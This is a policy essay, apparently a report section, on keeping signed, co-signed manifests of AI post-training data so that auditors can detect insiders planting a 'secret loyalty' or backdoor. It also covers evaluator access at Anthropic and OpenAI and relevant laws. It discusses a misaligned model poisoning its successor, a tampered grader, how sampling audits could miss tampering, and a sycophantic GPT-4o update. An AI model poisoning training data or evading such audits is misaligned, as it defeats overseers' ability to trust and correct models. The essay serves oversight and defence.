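An investigator might need to rely on a training record ten years after the run, and by then someone may have learned to forge its signatures. RSA, a widely used signature method, is secure only if nobody can find the two large prime factors of a public number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when two teams using AI coding agents reached 862 and then 896 bits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys.

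Most current RSA signatures use at least 2,048 bits. By the standard estimate for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. The new factoring record therefore mainly threatens old records signed with short keys. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are harder to plan for, because the companies haven't said which methods are affected.

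Website certificates don't have to last as long. Chrome's team expects certificates in its new quantum-resistant system to last at most 47 days, and encourages a lifetime of seven, but still expects every co-signer to use ML-DSA. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced that programme in February, before the December findings. A training log has even more reason to make the change.

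Suppose a reviewer approved a dataset in 2025 with an elliptic-curve signature, and in 2030 someone learns to forge such signatures. A forger could then create a false approval dated 2025, and the reviewer could deny signing the real one and blame a forger. The old signature would still pass its mathematical check, but the check would no longer show who signed.

The developer can prevent this by renewing the evidence while the old method is still secure. It hashes the old records with their signatures, builds a new Merkle tree from the hashes, and has the co-signers date and sign the root with ML-DSA. An auditor in 2030 can then see that the approval existed before anyone could have forged it. One new root can cover millions of old records. As a precaution, the co-signers could add a signature from SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hash functions. These signatures are larger,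 at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but the log needs only one per co-signer for each root.

Renewal has to happen before the old method fails, and the unpublished findings make it uncertain when that will be. For some signatures, the method may already have failed. A developer that renews a 2025 record now can prove that the record existed in December 2026, but not that someone signed it in 2025, unless an outsider stored its hash then.

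Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the developers that an outside auditor would want to examine, and they may know that a method is weak while the auditor still trusts it. They say they have restricted access to their findings and told the government about them, and no evidence has emerged that anyone has used the findings to forge a signature. An auditor would have to rely on the companies' word that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, although the NSA's call to adopt those standards is some independent support.

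The auditor should therefore choose the signature methods, and could require two based on different mathematical problems so that a forger would have to break both. The auditor should also keep copies of the roots, which would still be useful evidence even if every signature on them failed.

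## Whether developers would keep such records

These safeguards all depend on the developer keeping a record. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States yet requires a hashed and signed list of everything that enters post-training, so each company decides what to record and what to show outsiders.

### What developers have published

AI companies have published more about preventing model theft than about stopping insiders from tampering with training data. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the company's network. Anthropic's safety policy at the time did not promise protection against employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

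When Anthropic revised that policy in February 2026, its goals included keeping central records of its critical AI development work and having AI systems search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Such records could become a training log, but a stated goal doesn't show that the records exist or that an outsider could check them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a general description of Claude 4's data sources: public web pages, data from other companies, paid contractors and users who opted in, and material Anthropic generated.

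OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring several people to approve access to sensitive resources such as weights. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, summarises the company's controls as alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful behaviour, and monitoring.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) ties security to a model's capabilities, mainly to prevent theft of the weights. Google staff also helped design the model-signing format described earlier. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would restrict its most dangerous models to a small group of experts, with protection against hacking and theft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) aims to prevent motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models.

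None of the five companies' 2025 safety frameworks describes a signed manifest of post-training inputs or requires a second person to approve changes to training data. The companies may still have such controls. A developer has good reason not to explain its filters and approval rules to potential attackers, and engineers need some record of their runs. OpenAI evidently keeps such records, since it has agreed to show one outside assessor its "training intervention records", but outsiders can't tell whether an executive could alter them.

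### What outside evaluators can now see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier, such as a misaligned model poisoning its successor. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised similar access.

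#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 describes the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

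Anthropic's examples of excluded information don't include post-training data or logs, so METR could probably ask for them. But if Anthropic's risk team can't obtain a list of every file that a run read, METR may not be able to either. Excluding architecture would also prevent a replay check, although Anthropic says staff can share architectural details with explicit approval when they are especially relevant.

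Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls within them, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much readers may have to take on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain where they depended on missing evidence. An auditor's public report on training data might also have to give its conclusions while leaving out most of the evidence for them.

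Confidential access can still change an evaluator's conclusions. In an earlier review, under terms that did give Anthropic a veto, METR saw examples of worrying behaviour that the public version of a risk report omitted. 春夏冬 recounts that these examples led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, do reach some post-training material:

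- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can see selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, by sampling its checkpoints, the model's attempts and the monitoring records.
- Transluce has a six-week pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to selected post-training evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing.

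Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments is to check for off-record data. Apollo will ask whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' controls. The tampered grader that favoured one company's cloud service did not reward this, so Apollo could answer its question correctly without noticing such a change.

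Samples and selections are also poor tests of completeness. If OpenAI chooses which data is relevant, an insider can leave the forty-first file out of the selection. Random sampling by METR would be harder to manipulate, but it could miss tampering that affects few attempts. If an insider had tampered with 250 of the 8.2 million attempts in the example run from the section on recording, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. To look for undeclared inputs, an assessor would need the storage system's list of everything the run read.

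#### Conversations with employees

An engineer who has followed an improper order may be the best source of evidence, and OpenAI's rules make it harder for that person to talk. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

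Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce can bypass management and take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The public version can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would matter if someone put a secret loyalty into an internal research model and then used that model to train a public one.

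Gyges objected to such arrangements more generally a month before Anthropic announced its terms, arguing that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it granted. Anthropic gave up the veto on publication in the October terms, which answers part of this objection. Its leadership could still end the voluntary arrangement, although doing so would attract attention.

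### What the rules require

A law can require a developer to publish a summary of its data, to keep detailed records, or to let someone verify those records. Existing rules mostly concern summaries and safety plans, so a developer could comply with them and still have no way to detect an undeclared input.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training, but lets developers describe much of their private data in general terms. For run 17, the developer might mention conversations from a supplier and others that its own model generated, and adding 250 poisoned documents wouldn't change the summary.

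The Act also requires technical documentation for the regulator, covering the data's type and origin, how the developer selected and filtered it, and roughly how much there is. The Commission can request this documentation and, if it is insufficient, evaluate the model, with access that can include source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the documentation needn't include hashes or a log that an outsider has co-signed, so an investigator who arrived a year after the training run would have to rely on files the company had controlled throughout.

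The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to addressing the problem. Its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders. An executive who approved a change to the training data could argue that the change was therefore authorised. SB 53 also gives special protection to whistleblowers, but only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, which may exclude an engineer who prepares data.

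New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A secret loyalty could still go unreported because nobody had discovered it.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check whether a company follows its own published plan, they will examine its training records only if the plan mentions them, so a developer could narrow the audit by committing to less in its plan.

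The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has the nearest deadlines. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could include training manifests and outside co-signers. If they don't, the auditors may have little to check beyond what each company chooses to show them.

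### What records would cost

Computers can do most of the recording cheaply, but paying people to approve training runs is more expensive. If a company started 2,000 runs a day, most of them small experiments, and two people each spent ten minutes approving every run, approvals would take 667 hours a day, the full-time work of about 83 people. Researchers would also lose time waiting, and might group unrelated experiments under one approval to avoid the queue.

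The company could instead log every run automatically and ask people to approve only the runs whose results will be used outside the experiment. If 1% of runs produced a model for customers, or data for training another model, approval would take under seven hours a day. The system would have to block unapproved results from entering a main training run. A researcher whose small experiment turned out well would need approval before using its results elsewhere, but the log would already contain its inputs.

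Delays matter more when research is automated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same session would take about a fifth as long. A company that competes on speed has a strong reason to remove human steps, which would include signatures.

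Pistillo and colleagues also report that AI agents already supply the reward signal in some post-training runs, while people at Anthropic review at most about 0.0001% of agents' activity. A rule that somebody must read every input before signing would be unworkable, and people would probably sign without reading. People could more realistically approve the sources, graders and settings, and examine a random sample of the data. An AI agent could sign for the rest, but its signature would be weak evidence if the agent might share the loyalty the auditor is looking for.

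#### Secrets and personal data

Companies already resist disclosures much less detailed than a manifest. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets. Commitments would protect such secrets in the public log, but an auditor would still see some of them. Auditors may also work for several competing companies, which is why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR.

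Personal data creates a different conflict, because an auditor may want conversations that a user has asked the company to delete. The company can erase the conversation and the random number used in its commitment, leaving a value that reveals nothing about the text. The log would still show that an item had been there, but nobody could examine it again. An insider could therefore hide harmful examples by falsely claiming that users had asked to delete them. To limit this, the company could record who approved each deletion and let an auditor inspect a sample of requests before erasing the data.

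### What developers would gain

Records also help a company with its ordinary work. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With a complete manifest for each version, engineers can list everything that changed between a good model and a bad one.

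Reproducible training has commercial value too, since mismatched calculations had ruined the performance of Zhu and colleagues' model.

The effect on lawsuits is less predictable. A developer accused of training on someone's private files could use a complete record to show that it hadn't, but a record can also prove the accuser right. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. A company that fears similar claims may prefer to keep fewer records, or to delete them as soon as the law allows.

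These benefits give developers a reason to build most of a provenance system, but not the parts that would restrain their leaders. An engineer can find out why a model flatters people, for example, using a log that the chief executive can edit and that no outsider has co-signed.

Banerjee and Aarne make a related argument about markets. Companies invest in keeping their services running because they lose revenue as soon as there is an outage. They also have some reason to prevent tampering, which could damage their reputation, but the problem of tampering remains underexplored, and many of the safeguards impose what Banerjee and Aarne call "productivity taxes". They therefore expect that market incentives alone won't be enough to get the necessary research and engineering funded, and want research into safeguards that slow developers down less. The incentive to prevent a secret loyalty is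 weaker still, because customers can't avoid a defect they don't know about, and a leader who wants the loyalty doesn't want to find it.

### Ways to require records

#### Standards and government contracts

Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary NIST standards covering data provenance, approval by several people and monitoring for insider threats. The lowest of three levels would protect against criminals and disgruntled employees, with teams of about ten people and budgets of up to $1 million. The highest would protect against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. None of the levels is designed for a chief executive, who can give orders without a budget, so the standards would have to add that case explicitly.

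A company could ignore a voluntary standard, but the standard would still help because contracts and laws could refer to it instead of each defining a complete record.

Government customers could then refuse to buy a model without such a record. The US Defense Department's AI contracts had a potential value of $4.3 billion by August 2023, according to Banerjee and Aarne, so developers would take the threat of losing them seriously. They also propose government-led exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI companies' systems. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

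The teams trying to poison models would work on copies of the training systems, since attacking a real run might ruin it. A good result would show that the copy was well defended, but not that the company used the same controls on its real runs, especially any that an executive wanted to keep secret.

Procurement requirements also cannot always constrain a determined leader. A company can give up a contract, and a government that wants a model to serve its own interests can waive the requirement. The requirement would be harder to waive quietly if several governments and large private customers adopted it.

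#### Conditions of audit

A financial auditor who can't see a company's accounts can refuse to approve them. An AI auditor could likewise refuse to give a favourable opinion unless the company provided four things:

- hashes of each manifest before training started
- storage and scheduling records directly from the systems that produced them
- a free choice of which runs to examine
- permission to report any refusal publicly.

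Apollo and Transluce can already explain how limits on their work affected their conclusions, but they lack a financial auditor's leverage because OpenAI doesn't need their approval to release a model. An auditor's refusal to give a favourable opinion would matter much more if a customer, insurer or regulator required one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws. If leadership is suspected of tampering, however, the delay would also give the suspects time to destroy evidence, so the auditor should already hold copies of the log's roots and be free to alert a regulator immediately.

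#### Law

Only a law could make a company keep records if its leaders don't want to and it doesn't need government contracts. The law would have to require the log, give a regulator the power to inspect it, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company spending billions on computing could easily afford. The EU's fines of up to 3% of turnover are much harder to ignore.

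Even a large fine falls on the company's shareholders rather than on the executive who gave the order. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports personally, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A law could similarly require chief executives to certify that a model's manifest is complete. Executives would then find it harder to plead ignorance, and staff who prepared the certificate would have a reason to ask questions.

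The threat of punishment might not deter someone who expected a secretly loyal model to put them beyond the reach of the courts. To guard against this, the law would need to bar companies from deploying a model, or using it to train a successor, until outside co-signers had logged its manifest. Small experiments could be exempt. A regulator would still have to inspect the machines, since a company willing to break the law could run an unlogged model in secret.

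A head of state might also exempt a company in return for the model's loyalty. A company that sells in both the United States and Europe would be harder to exempt, because the European Commission could still demand its records and has no obvious reason to protect a model that serves an American president.
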